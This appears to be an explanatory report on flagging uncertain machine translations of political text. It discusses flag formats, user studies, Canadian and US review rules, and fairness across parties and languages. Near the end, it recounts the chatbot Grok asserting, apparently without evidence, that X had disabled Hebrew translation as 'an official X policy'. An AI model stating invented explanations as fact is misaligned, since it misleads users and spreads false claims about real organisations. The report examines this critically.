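The rule is harder to defend when a false claim could get someone hurt before they have time to check it. If someone falsely posts that a city's water supply is poisoned, waiting for the reader to ask a question is a poor safeguard, and a social network may reasonably attach a warning. But people who read the post in its original language are in just as much danger, so the network should put the warning on the post itself, where readers of every language will see it, and leave the translation as it is.

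## The forms a flag can take and how readers use them

In the invented French headline *Le ministre aurait remercié l'enquêteur*, the verb *remercier* could have its usual meaning, "to thank", or it could be a polite way of saying that the minister dismissed the investigator from his job. Under either reading, *aurait* marks the claim as hearsay. A system that translates the headline as "The minister thanked the investigator" presents hearsay as fact and leaves out the possibility that the minister abused power by dismissing the investigator.

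A system that recognised the problem could flag it in at least eight ways:

| Form | What it might look like | What it tells a reader who knows no French |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Automatic translation. May contain errors." | A machine wrote the English |
| Confidence score | "Confidence: 70%" | Something may be wrong |
| Highlighted word | "thanked" in yellow | Which word is in doubt |
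| Alternative renderings | "thanked (or dismissed)" | Both meanings of the verb |
| Translator's note | "The French verb can mean 'thanked' or 'dismissed', and its form marks the claim as unconfirmed." | Both meanings, and that the claim is hearsay |
| Back-translation | *Le ministre a remercié l'enquêteur.* | Nothing |
| Clarifying question | "Did the minister thank the investigator or dismiss him?" | Both meanings, but the reader can't answer |
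| Referral to a human | "Ask a translator to check this before you quote it." | Not to rely on the sentence yet |

The general disclaimer is the easiest of these to add and the least useful, because it applies equally to every sentence on the page. It may still affect how much people trust the page as a whole. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a survey of research on how people use these tools, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues report that readers can judge identical translations differently depending on whether the label credits a machine or a person. NHK's subtitles carried two such disclaimers, but neither helped viewers judge whether the name of the islands was translated correctly.

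A confidence score is risky next to an allegation because readers can mistake "70%" beside a claim about a minister for the odds that the claim is true. The word "unconfirmed" is also ambiguous because it could describe the story or the translation. A flag on an allegation should make clear whether the allegation or its translation is in doubt.

Highlighting shows where the problem is but not what it is, and it can't mark the missing "reportedly". Alternative renderings are the shortest form that gives the reader the missing meaning. They suit *remercier* because two English words cover the whole difference. They suit *emmerder* less well because a reader who sees "bug" and "piss off" side by side still needs a note to tell how rude the president was.

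Back-translation helps only people who know the source language. A French speaker would notice that *aurait* had become *a*, which no longer marks the claim as hearsay. But *remercié* comes back unchanged, so the back-translation doesn't reveal its second meaning, even to a French speaker.

The best treatment of this headline combines a better translation with a small flag: "The minister reportedly thanked (or dismissed) the investigator."

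### Where each form fits

A live subtitle stays on screen for a few seconds and can't be used to ask anyone a question. It has room for "reportedly" and perhaps a second verb. The broadcaster can attach a full note to the recording later.

A chatbot can print both versions of an ambiguous passage, explain the difference and answer follow-up questions. If the user is a minister's press officer translating the minister's statement, the chatbot can also ask which meaning is right.

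On a social network, most people scroll past a translated post, and a note under every doubtful sentence would annoy them. Because the network controls the share button, it could keep a short flag on the post and show the full note only when somebody tries to share the translation, which is when one person's misunderstanding could spread to others.

Flags can also get lost in copying. If a journalist pastes the sentence into an email, a yellow highlight may disappear and a pop-up note certainly will. Writing "thanked (or dismissed)" in the text itself is clumsier, but it survives copying. Services that translate thousands of articles for analysts should store each flag with its sentence so that the flag also appears in search results.

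### What products show

Consumer products already use some of these forms, mostly for problems other than political ones. In 2018 Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations of some short phrases. For the Turkish *o bir doktor*, for example, it gives "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". DeepL lets users click on a word to see alternatives, but this helps only readers who already suspect that word. In 2025 it launched Clarify, a feature for paying customers that asks about ambiguities, such as a word with several meanings, without the user having to notice them first. But the person who requested the translation may be unable to answer the questions.

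Social networks such as Facebook and X let readers view the original post, which helps bilingual people and anyone willing to paste it into a second translator. Chatbots have no fixed way to show uncertainty. They will usually list the ambiguous passages in a text if a user asks, but the models tested earlier seldom pointed out an ambiguity unprompted.

Canada's federal Translation Bureau built GCtranslate for civil servants and trained it on its own translators' work. The bureau launched it in one department in June 2025, where about 800 people a day used it to translate an average of one million words, according to *GCtranslate*, a staff presentation by Public Services and Procurement Canada. The wider roll-out began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027. By June 2026, civil servants had translated more than 300 million words with it, according to the Government of Canada's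 *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a presentation for the agency's staff, combines a general disclaimer with a referral. It tells staff to review every translation carefully and to consider whether a mistake could damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or lawsuits, endanger someone, or violate the Official Languages Act. It lists speeches, news releases, official social media posts and reports to Cabinet among the documents where errors could be serious, and informal emails, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings among the suitable uses. It refers staff to a service called "Ask a translator", which offers advice and revision, typically within one business day.

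This guidance uses the type of document to estimate the harm (L in the earlier decision rule) and leaves out the chance that the reader will be misled (p). That is sensible when nobody has reliable confidence scores, but it is coarse. An informal email can quote an accusation, and the minutes of a meeting can record who made it, while a harmless ten-page web page goes to a translator in full.

The presentation's slide on errors has a single example, the English "Bin" translated as *Poubelle*. *Poubelle* is the ordinary French word for a rubbish bin, so it must have been wrong for the context, perhaps because Bin was somebody's name. A civil servant who knows both languages would spot the error immediately, but one who reads only French might find the word odd without knowing what had gone wrong.

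On 3 November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported "a ton of translating errors" in GCtranslate's first six months. Even a good system could fit that description, since one mistake per 10,000 words would add up to 30,000 mistakes over 300 million words. For flagging, it matters more how many of the errors were serious and how many reached the public without a translator's review.

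### Deciding whether to share a translation

The most useful experiment on the forms themselves comes from Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*. The participants spoke only one language. They saw a text and its machine translation, decided whether the translation was good enough to share, then received some feedback and decided again. The researchers compared four kinds:

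- highlights on the words that seemed wrong
- a language model's explanation of the errors
- a back-translation
- a table of questions and answers

To make such a table, a program writes questions about the text's content, answers each one first from the source and then from the translation, and prints the answers side by side. For the invented headline, one question could be "Is it certain that this happened?" The answer from the French is "No, it is a report", and the answer from the English is "Yes". A person who can't read the translation can still see that the two answers conflict.

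Every form except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions and their *appropriate reliance*, meaning that they accepted good translations and rejected bad ones more often. The tables helped most. Participants also rated them the most helpful, the most trustworthy and the least mentally tiring, even though they had the most to read, possibly because comparing two short answers is easier than interpreting a highlighted word.

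Highlighting may have failed because the participants could not read the language they were translating into. A highlight on a Spanish word means little to someone who knows no Spanish. People reading foreign news, however, can read the translation, so a highlight on "thanked" at least points to a word they understand.

The question tables may lose some of their advantage in that direction. Ki and colleagues' participants could check the answers against the source themselves. A reader who knows no French has to trust a model to answer from the French headline, and if that model also translates *remercié* as "thanked", the two columns will match and wrongly reassure the reader. Using a different model for the table would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models often default to the same common meaning.

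*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which physicians decided whether to show patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Automatic quality estimates helped the physicians rely on the translations more appropriately. Back-translation helped them detect more of the potentially harmful errors, many of which the quality estimates had missed.

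Back-translation has done less well when people write the text themselves. In an experiment that Zouhar and colleagues published in 2021, people composed messages for translation into a language they didn't know. Carpuat and colleagues report that seeing a back-translation made them more confident in the translation but did not improve its quality. Both findings can be right, because the physicians were checking a finished text for dangerous mistakes, while the writers were trying to produce a good one. A smooth back-translation can reassure a writer even when the translation is bad. In the Singlish study, the back-translations that looked closest to the original came from the translations that people rated worst.

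The survey describes some simpler aids for people reading foreign text. Highlighting key words in the source and the translation helped readers understand difficult passages. These highlights mark what matters in a sentence, not errors. Several studies also found benefits from showing output from more than one translation tool. If one tool writes "thanked" and the other "dismissed", the reader can see that the verb is a problem even though neither tool flagged it. Agreement on "thanked" tells the reader nothing about whether the word is right, but may still make them trust it more.

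### Highlights for professional editors

Professional translators often correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, a job called *post-editing*. They know both languages, so they should benefit most from a highlighted word. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch.

First, three translators per language corrected the machine translations, and the researchers used their edits to make a set of human highlights. A passage counted as a minor error if two of the three had changed it, and as a major error if all three had. Then 12 other translators per language edited the same 64 documents, which were biomedical abstracts and social media posts totalling 8,744 English words. Of the four groups they worked in, one saw no highlights, one saw the human highlights, one saw highlights from the estimator XCOMET,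 and one saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers had sorted the translators by speed beforehand so that each group had a fast, an average and a slow one. Six more professionals per language judged the quality of a sample of the results.

None of the highlights made editors consistently faster. In a statistical model of editing time, the editor and the segment mattered far more than the type of highlight. The model explained 93% of the variation with those two factors and 41% without them. Highlights sped up the Italian group significantly but made little difference for the Dutch group.

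The type of text mattered too. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed on a later set of documents without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to three times. Political text has features of both, since a senator's angry post resembles the social media texts and a draft law has the dense terminology of a biomedical abstract. These results therefore don't predict whether highlights would speed up or slow down translators of political text.

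Human highlights did only modestly better than automatic ones, which is the most discouraging result for developers. If highlights based on what three professionals agreed on don't help much, more accurate error detection will not by itself make highlighting useful. The evidence is thin, though, because each group had only three translators per language, so one unusually fast person could change a group's average considerably.

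Catching a mistranslated threat matters more than speed. To test thoroughness, the researchers planted 13 critical errors in the texts, including negated statements and altered numbers. All three sets of highlights covered most of them. That is encouraging, but planted errors are easier to detect than a system's own, and an editor still has to notice that the highlight on a dropped "not" matters more than the ones around it.

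### What a colour means

Several researchers have proposed colouring every word by the model's confidence. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Translation Tasks*, Park, Farooq and colleagues (2025) built a web page that does this for translations from English into German, French and Romanian. Words the model gave a high probability appear in cool colours, and the others in warm ones. The models were versions of T5, which was already old in 2025.

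Park and colleagues did not test the tool with readers, so their conclusion that it improves understanding remains a hypothesis. They compared the probabilities with automatic quality scores and found a roughly linear relationship. Average confidence mostly fell between 0.7 and 0.9, which they acknowledge makes the values hard to interpret.

In one of their examples, two models gave exactly the same German translation with different probabilities, so it appeared in different colours. A reader comparing the two would think one was safer, although the words were the same. This is a deeper problem, because the colours describe the model's state and readers want to know about the translation.

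Colour would also mislead readers of the invented headline. A model that always translates *remercié* as "thanked" would show that word in blue, while "investigator" might appear in orange because "detective" would also work. Readers would then trust "thanked" and doubt "investigator", even though "investigator" is harmless.

Simple words such as "low", "medium" and "high" may serve readers better than a gradient. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels helped people make better-calibrated decisions. In the same research, people tended to trust a model more when it displayed its uncertainty, particularly on difficult or high-stakes decisions. The added trust is good if the displayed uncertainty is accurate, but nobody knows how accurate it is for Kannada or Dhivehi, so displaying it could increase trust in a bad translation.

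### How flags can do harm

Readers may soon start ignoring flags. If 8% of flags mark a real error, as in one of the earlier examples, a reader who carefully checks the first twelve has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, and many readers who find none will not check the thirteenth.

How much harm an unneeded flag does depends on its form. A highlight on a correct word wastes readers' time and leads them to take highlights less seriously. A translation that gives both meanings, such as "thanked (or dismissed)", is still informative if "thanked" turns out to be right, because the French can mean either. For ambiguous passages, a system can therefore reduce apparent false alarms by giving the possible meanings of the source instead of warning that the translation may be wrong.

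Flags can also make readers too trusting of everything without one. Let r be the share of errors that the system flags, and u the share of the remaining errors that a reader would still catch. If the reader acts on every flag, then

share of errors caught = r + (1 − r) × u

Weak flags are most dangerous for careful readers, who may check less once they have flags. Suppose an analyst with no flags catches 30% of errors by comparing suspicious sentences with a second translation. The analyst then gets a system that flags 25% of errors, stops checking most other sentences, and catches only 5% of the unflagged errors. The total falls from 30% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 29%. With a system that flags 65% of errors, the total would be about 67%, even with the same drop in checking. A reader who never checked anything can only gain, since even the weaker system raises the total from zero to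 25%.

Fluency adds to this misplaced trust. Carpuat and colleagues report that clumsy or ungrammatical output lowers people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can be more misleading. A service should therefore at least state which passages it has checked and for what. A note such as "We looked for missing negations and changed numbers" is more honest than leaving the page unmarked.

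A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong highlight because it gives the reader new information. Suppose a system translates *La maire a remercié les électeurs* as "The mayor thanked the voters" and adds a note that the verb "can also mean 'dismissed'." *Remercier* does have that meaning, but readers would see that it doesn't apply here, since mayors don't employ voters. If the sentence were about the mayor's chief of staff at a farewell party, the same note could start a rumour. A system should add a note only if the second meaning fits the sentence and its context, and it should quote the foreign word so that a bilingual reader can correct the note.

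In the experiment with people deciding what to share, the language model's explanations improved decisions overall, even though models make mistakes. The question tables, which leave the conclusion to the reader, helped more.

These results may not hold for partisan readers. A physician wants the patient to get the right instructions, and a professional editor is paid to be accurate. Someone who already dislikes the minister has a reason to read "thanked (or dismissed)" as "dismissed" and to share only that version, in which case the flag would have supplied the accusation. Putting "reportedly" in the sentence itself offers some protection, but a motivated reader can drop that word too. None of the studies above measured this, so their results are better evidence of whether people can understand a flag than of whether they will want to heed it.

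### Rules that require a human check

Some governments require human review of certain machine translations instead of leaving the decision to the reader. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557, the part of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health care. As issued, the rule required a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. It applied to health programmes and insurers that receive federal money, so it did not cover news sites or social networks.

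Two of those conditions concern the stakes, and the third concerns the difficulty of the source. Any one of them is enough to require review. A simple sentence about a dose needs review because a mistake could hurt someone, and a figurative sentence needs it even if the consequences of a mistake seem minor. A similar rule for political text would cover nearly every speech, because politicians use figurative language so often.

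Canada has a rule that applies to political text. The *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, published by the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada in May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default tool for routine internal translation. For "high-impact translations", such as anything public-facing or written for a minister, departments must have a professional translator review the result. The government plans to reassess the notice within two years.

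Other official advice is less firm. Parks Canada "strongly" recommends consulting the Translation Bureau about high-visibility content, and the staff presentation suggests its revision service "for peace of mind". A civil servant who has seen only one of these could easily conclude that review is optional. The Government of Canada's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* lists questions to ask before using any AI translator, and a "yes" to any of them means a professional should review the translation or do it all. One question is whether an error could misinform someone. Almost any error could, so a person who took this literally would send everything to a professional.

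There are not enough translators to check every machine translation. If a reviser can check 5,000 words a day (an illustrative assumption), checking the million words that one department translated daily would take 200 revisers. Checking only the riskiest 1% would take two. Referral to a human is practical only if something selects the passages first, and a passage-level flag could do this more precisely than a list of document types.

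The supply of translators is also shrinking. The Translation Bureau plans to lose 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). In its plan, the bureau cites falling demand, as departments turn to free online tools or buy their own AI systems. The cuts will include managers and administrators as well as translators, and the government says the number could change with demand. Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, responded that a qualified professional still needs to be involved to avoid errors.

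A review rule also has little effect on people who use other tools without telling anyone. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, in which 33% had used machine translation at work. Formal training was uncommon, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. The survey included police officers, who may have to decide within minutes whether a translated post is a threat. A one-day turnaround is too slow for them, so the software has to show the alternative meaning, and officers need an interpreter they can phone before making an arrest.

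## Whether flags can treat political sides equally

A flag on a politician's speech affects the politician as well as the reader. If a website marks one party's translated speeches with warnings and leaves its rival's speeches clean, readers may trust the first party less, and its supporters may accuse the website of bias. The argument for flagging political text despite this risk has three premises:

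1. A translation service owes readers notice when a consequential rendering rests on a choice.
2. Developers can settle which choices are consequential without taking sides.
3. A system can apply that standard evenly.

### What a service owes its readers

Translation systems have a duty to give notice because readers who don't know the source language can't detect its ambiguities themselves. Someone who knows no French can't tell from "The minister thanked the investigator" that the original verb might mean "dismissed", however carefully they read. The duty is stronger when the reader never asked for a translation. X began translating posts automatically for users around the world in April 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and anyone who prefers the original has to turn the feature off.

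Machine translation services have a duty to tell readers about consequential word choices, even though choosing words is a translator's job and nobody expects a footnote for each choice. A client can ask a human translator about a doubtful passage and hold them responsible for a bad decision, but someone reading machine-translated posts on X can do neither. The duty has to stop at consequential choices, because flagging every choice would bury the important ones.

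Models' default behaviour doesn't determine what readers should be told. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-language test built from situations where ethical approaches to translation conflict. Current models mostly favoured "faithful representation" of the source. A model can follow that principle and still not flag a passage that has two equally faithful English versions.

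### Triggers that don't depend on the subject

A developer who uses a list of sensitive topics, such as immigration, terrorism and abortion, to decide what to flag is making a political choice. If the list includes immigration but not taxation, a party that campaigns against immigration will get more flags than one that campaigns against taxes, although a mistranslated tax pledge can mislead voters just as badly.

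A better approach is to trigger flags by the kind of statement, such as an accusation, an insult or a threat. A translation of "The minister allegedly embezzled funds" needs to keep "allegedly" whichever party the minister belongs to. A developer can test this by swapping the party names in a passage and checking that the flag stays the same.

Such a rule can be neutral and still affect parties unequally. Opposition parties often accuse the government of wrongdoing, so they will probably get more flags. That seems acceptable, because a mistranslation could present their accusations as fact. The flag protects the accused minister from a false report and the speaker from seeming to claim more than they did.

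People also disagree about which statements belong in these categories. *Grok Suspends Hebrew Translations on X* (Elhusseiny, 2025), an article on the Arab fact-checking site Misbar, describes Meta's decision to remove posts that use "Zionist" in a derogatory way. Meta presented this as a measure against antisemitism, while Elhusseiny calls it an anti-Palestinian change. Designers of a system that flags insults must decide when "Zionist" counts as one.

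A translation system can avoid some unequal treatment of political sides by comparing the translation with the source. If a Hebrew article uses the word for "terrorist" and the English translation uses "militant", a note can read "The Hebrew word means 'terrorist'". The system only needs to recognise that the two words differ, without deciding which one fits the people in the article.

### Where neutral triggers fail

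Both methods fail on disputed names. "The ship sailed past the Senkaku Islands" contains no accusation, insult or threat, so a rule based on the kind of statement would not flag it.

Comparing source and translation can catch a system switching names, as when NHK's "Senkaku" became "Diaoyu", but not a name whose political meaning changes when it is translated literally. The Israeli government's ordinary Hebrew name for the West Bank translates literally as "Judea and Samaria". An Israeli official who uses it in Hebrew may be following standard government usage, but in English the phrase usually signals support for Israel's claim to the territory. Writing "West Bank" instead would hide the speaker's choice of name. Detecting this problem requires information beyond the words themselves, about who uses each name and what readers will infer from it.

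A rule that flagged every place with different names in two languages would avoid political judgement, but it would also flag Germany, which is *Allemagne* in French. To flag the Senkaku Islands but not Germany, the developer would need a list of disputes. Putting the islands on that list would itself be taking a position, because Japan's government denies that there is any dispute over their sovereignty to resolve.

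The developer could flag every place for which two governments use different official names in the same language. This is a public rule that anyone can check, but it favours peoples who have a government, because a name that only a stateless minority uses would never qualify.

Developers can't choose which passages to flag with complete neutrality, but they can publish their rules and list of names, use the same wording for every entry, and let people on each side challenge the list. "China calls these islands Diaoyu" is a better note than "disputed islands" because neither the Chinese nor the Japanese government would deny it.

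### One rule, applied in two languages

An impartial rule can have biased results if the software enforces it better in one language than in another. Elhusseiny reports that Meta had an automatic classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so it removed Arabic posts more often. A study Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found that Meta enforced its rules too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. For content from Palestine, Meta also reduced how certain its filters had to be before hiding a hostile comment, from 80% to 25%.

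These examples concern moderation, but a translation service could make the same mistakes. It might have a good detector for Arabic threats and a poor one for Hebrew threats, or use a lower threshold for one of them. A lower threshold is reasonable where mistakes would do more harm, but a developer should also apply it to equally dangerous statements by the other side.

The same model can also lean left or right depending on which way it is translating. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, compared three models on controversial texts containing terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating from Hebrew into English and right when translating from English into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 kept closer to the source. All three models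 are now old, but the result is a good reason to test both directions of translation. A developer who tested only Hebrew to English would have concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a left-wing bias, and might have applied a correction that increased its rightward lean from English into Hebrew.

A study of Russian and Ukrainian is more relevant to notes than to translations. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a May 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov wrote in Russian in one conversation and in Ukrainian in the other. The Russian analysis called the signatories a "quasi-elite" and treated their statement as an attempt to limit an elected president's power. The Ukrainian analysis called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and treated the statement as a legitimate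 check on that power.

Smirnov found differences in ChatGPT's political analysis of the document, not in its translation, although Gorovaia and colleagues, who ran the recipe experiment, cite the study as evidence that translation is politically biased. Smirnov also used only one document and one conversation per language, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The study still suggests a danger for flags, because a translator's note is a small piece of analysis. A system could translate a speech identically for two audiences but explain it differently to each. The two analyses did agree on the facts, including the document's date, the kinds of groups that signed it and Zelensky's 73% of the vote, so notes that stick to wording and checkable facts should be safer than notes on a speaker's aims.

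General tests of accuracy may not reveal such a slant. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) tested models with neutral English statements about events in the Russia-Ukraine war, each paired with texts written from the Russian and Ukrainian sides. They measured which side's texts a model's output resembled more, and looked at features such as emotional language and place names. Each model had a leaning that persisted across prompts and that standard measures of factual accuracy missed.

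### Better translations for the large parties

The most extensive evidence on parties comes from Lerner and Yvon's study of European Parliament speeches from 2011. They used five openly available models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to translate 23,386 sentences in all 420 directions between 21 languages, which produced about 9.8 million translations per model.

Each of the eight political groups received 0 to 7 points for its rank in every translation direction, a method borrowed from voting called a *Borda count*. If the speaker's group made no difference, every group would average about 3.5 points over the 420 directions.

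They did this with two metrics, COMET and BLEU. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study:

| Group | Politics | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | Radical left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 5.08 | 5.47 |
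| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens and regionalists | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Alliance of Liberals and Democrats | Liberal | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Conservative | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | Eurosceptic right | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members of no group | Mixed, many far right | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large left-wing and right-wing parties and the liberals did well, while the radical left and members who belonged to no group did badly. This pattern held for all five models on both metrics, and it doesn't fit a simple left-wing or right-wing bias.

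The result for the Greens is less certain because they ranked second to last by COMET but scored slightly above average by BLEU. A follow-up, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), describes the Greens as poorly translated, which fits their COMET ranking but not their BLEU score.

The points also exaggerate the differences, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge, because a group that always loses by a tiny margin gets 0. In BLEU scores, Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English averaged 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the radical left, a gap of 1.8 points. Across target languages, the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from less than 1 point to nearly 4. The source language mattered much more. Translations into English scored 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

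Parties discuss different subjects, which could explain some of the gap. Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee linked to each speech as a rough guide to its topic, and party still had a separate effect in most translation directions. They also checked the language the member originally spoke in. Measured by COMET, party still had an effect in at least 405 of the 420 directions for every model, but measured by BLEU, it had an effect in only 179 for one of the smaller models. With this many sentences, a statistical test can detect differences too small for a reader to notice.

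The cause could be the models' training data, but it could also be the speeches or the human translations. Both metrics compare a model's output with the Parliament's own translation. If outsiders use more sarcasm and unusual imagery, the Parliament's translators may have translated their speeches more freely, and an accurate machine translation would then score lower because its wording differs. The follow-up paper examines whether translation quality is related to *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A link could mean that models do better on the kind of political language they saw most in training, but it could also mean that speeches with high perplexity are harder for anyone to translate.

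No human judges rated the translations, and Lerner and Yvon say people should confirm the results before anyone acts on them. The study also measured average quality rather than critical errors, so a party's translations could have slightly worse BLEU scores but no more dropped negations than its rivals' translations.

### When an honest system flags one party more

Suppose, for illustration, that a system seriously mistranslates 8% of party A's sentences and 4% of party B's. A calibrated system will report twice as much risk for A on average, and it will flag A about twice as often. In this example, the system translates 1,000 sentences from each party:

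| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated sentences | 80 | 40 |
| Mistranslations the system flags | 60 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Good translations it wrongly flags | 60 of 920 (6.5%) | 30 of 960 (3.1%) |
| Total flags | 120 | 60 |
| Flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

The system is fair by one standard, because a flagged translation has a 50% chance of being wrong for either party. But it is twice as likely to flag a correct translation of party A as a correct translation of party B, which is unfair by another standard.

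Better programming alone can't remove this conflict. The earlier formula for the share of flags that are right can be rearranged to give the false alarm rate:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − s) / s

As before, f is the false alarm rate, r the share of errors caught and b the error rate. Let s be the share of flags that are right. If r and s are the same for both parties, the party with the higher b must have the higher f, unless the flags are always right, in which case s is 1 and f is 0 for both. The conflict also disappears if the system makes mistakes equally often for both parties. The same conflict arises in criminal justice, where courts use software to predict which defendants will reoffend.

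If a detector has the same error rates for two parties, its flags will be right more often for the party whose translations contain a higher share of errors. For example, a system might translate 1,000 sentences from each party and get 80 of party A's wrong but only 40 of party B's. A detector that catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good translations would then produce 60 correct flags and 46 false alarms for party A, and 30 correct flags and 48 false alarms for party B. A flag would be right 57% of the time for party A but only 38% for party B. Readers who treat all flags alike will trust party A's flagged sentences too much, or party B's too little.

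One argument for equal calibration is that someone deciding whether to quote a sentence wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Party A's translations are worse than party B's. If the service limited A to 60 flags to match B's total, and half of those flags were still right, 50 of A's mistranslations would go unflagged, compared with 10 of B's. Limiting the flags to appear fair would therefore lead to party A's own supporters being misquoted more often.

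One argument for equal error rates is that they are fairer to speakers. A member of party A who spoke clearly and was translated correctly has done nothing to deserve a warning. Party A gets extra false alarms because the software is worse at handling its speeches, and readers may mistake those alarms for a sign that the party is evasive or dishonest.

When flags only inform readers, calibration should take priority. This is unfair to party A, but the remedy is to translate its speeches better, for instance by sending more of them to a human reviser. Reducing A's error rate to 4% would remove the conflict, whereas hiding flags would leave the errors in place. The service can also use flags that reflect less badly on the speaker, such as a second translation instead of a warning colour.

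Equal false alarm rates matter more if the service acts on the flagged posts. If a social network shows them to fewer people, each false alarm penalizes someone whose words it translated correctly. A network that can't achieve equal rates shouldn't use translation flags this way.

A system can be calibrated for each party without knowing which party a speaker belongs to. The same sentence in the same context is equally likely to be mistranslated whoever says it, so the system should base its estimate on the vocabulary, grammar and subject. If it used party membership instead, it would flag a speaker's simple sentences because other members of the party had said things that were hard to translate.

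Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment either, because errors can distort each party's message differently. A system could mistranslate 4% of each party's sentences but make one party sound more extreme and the other more moderate. The stance tests that Shafiabadi and Yvon adapted could reveal this difference if run separately for each party.

### The dispute over Hebrew posts on X

In November 2025 a rumour spread that X had stopped translating Hebrew. It seems to have begun with a post advertising a new single by an Israeli pop group, according to The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it’s not*. An account called Red Pill Media shared a screenshot of an error message about Hebrew and claimed that X had disabled translation "because Jews were calling for genocide on this app without getting suspended". The post drew more than two million views, according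 to *Hebrew Translations on X*, an article by the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting.

Somebody then asked X's chatbot, Grok, for the reason. Grok replied that X had disabled Hebrew translation because inaccurate translations amplified calls for violence. When a journalist asked whether this was X's policy, Grok called it "an official X policy", according to Israel Hayom's *The strange case of X and Hebrew policy* (2025). X had not commented. The newspaper warned that Grok might have invented the policy, and noted that Hebrew posts still seemed to have the usual translation link.

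Two days later, Elhusseiny reported the suspension as fact. *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew*, on al-bab, a website about the Arab world, reported instead that users could translate some Hebrew posts but got an error message for others. It took seriously Grok's claim that X was withholding translations of inflammatory posts, and said translation had since returned to normal.

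The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others:

| Claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Grok told users that X had disabled Hebrew translation | Established, since its replies were public |
| X disabled translation of all Hebrew posts | Contradicted by several reports that it still worked |
| The screenshot showed an X error message | Probably false, since The Forward and HonestReporting both traced it to Apple's translation tool |
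| X's own tool failed on some Hebrew posts | Plausible but unsettled, with mixed Hebrew and English text as a possible cause |
| X withheld translations on purpose | Alleged, with Grok's replies as the only evidence |
| X did this to hide incitement by Israelis | Alleged by users, without evidence |

The critics had some reason to be suspicious, because violent Hebrew posts existed and Chinese translation services have silently removed political sentences. But an error message on an advertisement for a pop song was not evidence that X was doing the same.

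People could interpret the supposed gap in opposite ways. Many users thought X was protecting Israelis by hiding what they wrote. Grok's explanation implied that Hebrew speakers needed protection from translations that made them sound more violent than they were. Its example, reported by al-bab, was a sports fan's boast that "we slaughtered them in the game". Others could object that X had singled out Hebrew for worse treatment.

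A specific error message would have made these stories less plausible. If Apple's tool was responsible, the message could have read "Apple Translate does not support Hebrew". If X's tool had failed, it could have read "X could not translate this post because it mixes Hebrew and English". Users would then have known whose software had failed and why.

The message has to be based on a record of what the software did. Grok had no evident access to such a record, and The Forward suggests that it repeated theories users had already posted on X. A translation service that lets a language model guess why a sentence is missing could likewise admit to political bias when the cause was a technical fault. The service should use a fixed message for each known cause and tell the reader when the cause is unknown.

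## Training a translator to flag, and testing it

A program can print a fixed message when a translation fails for a known technical reason, but only a model can tell readers that a French verb has a second meaning. Simply asking a model for its doubts doesn't work very well. Marashian and colleagues had language models list the parts of a translation they were unsure about. Llama 3 70B averaged an F1 score of 0.14 for finding wrong tokens, compared with 0.06 for random labels. Developers would probably have to train models to flag uncertain passages.

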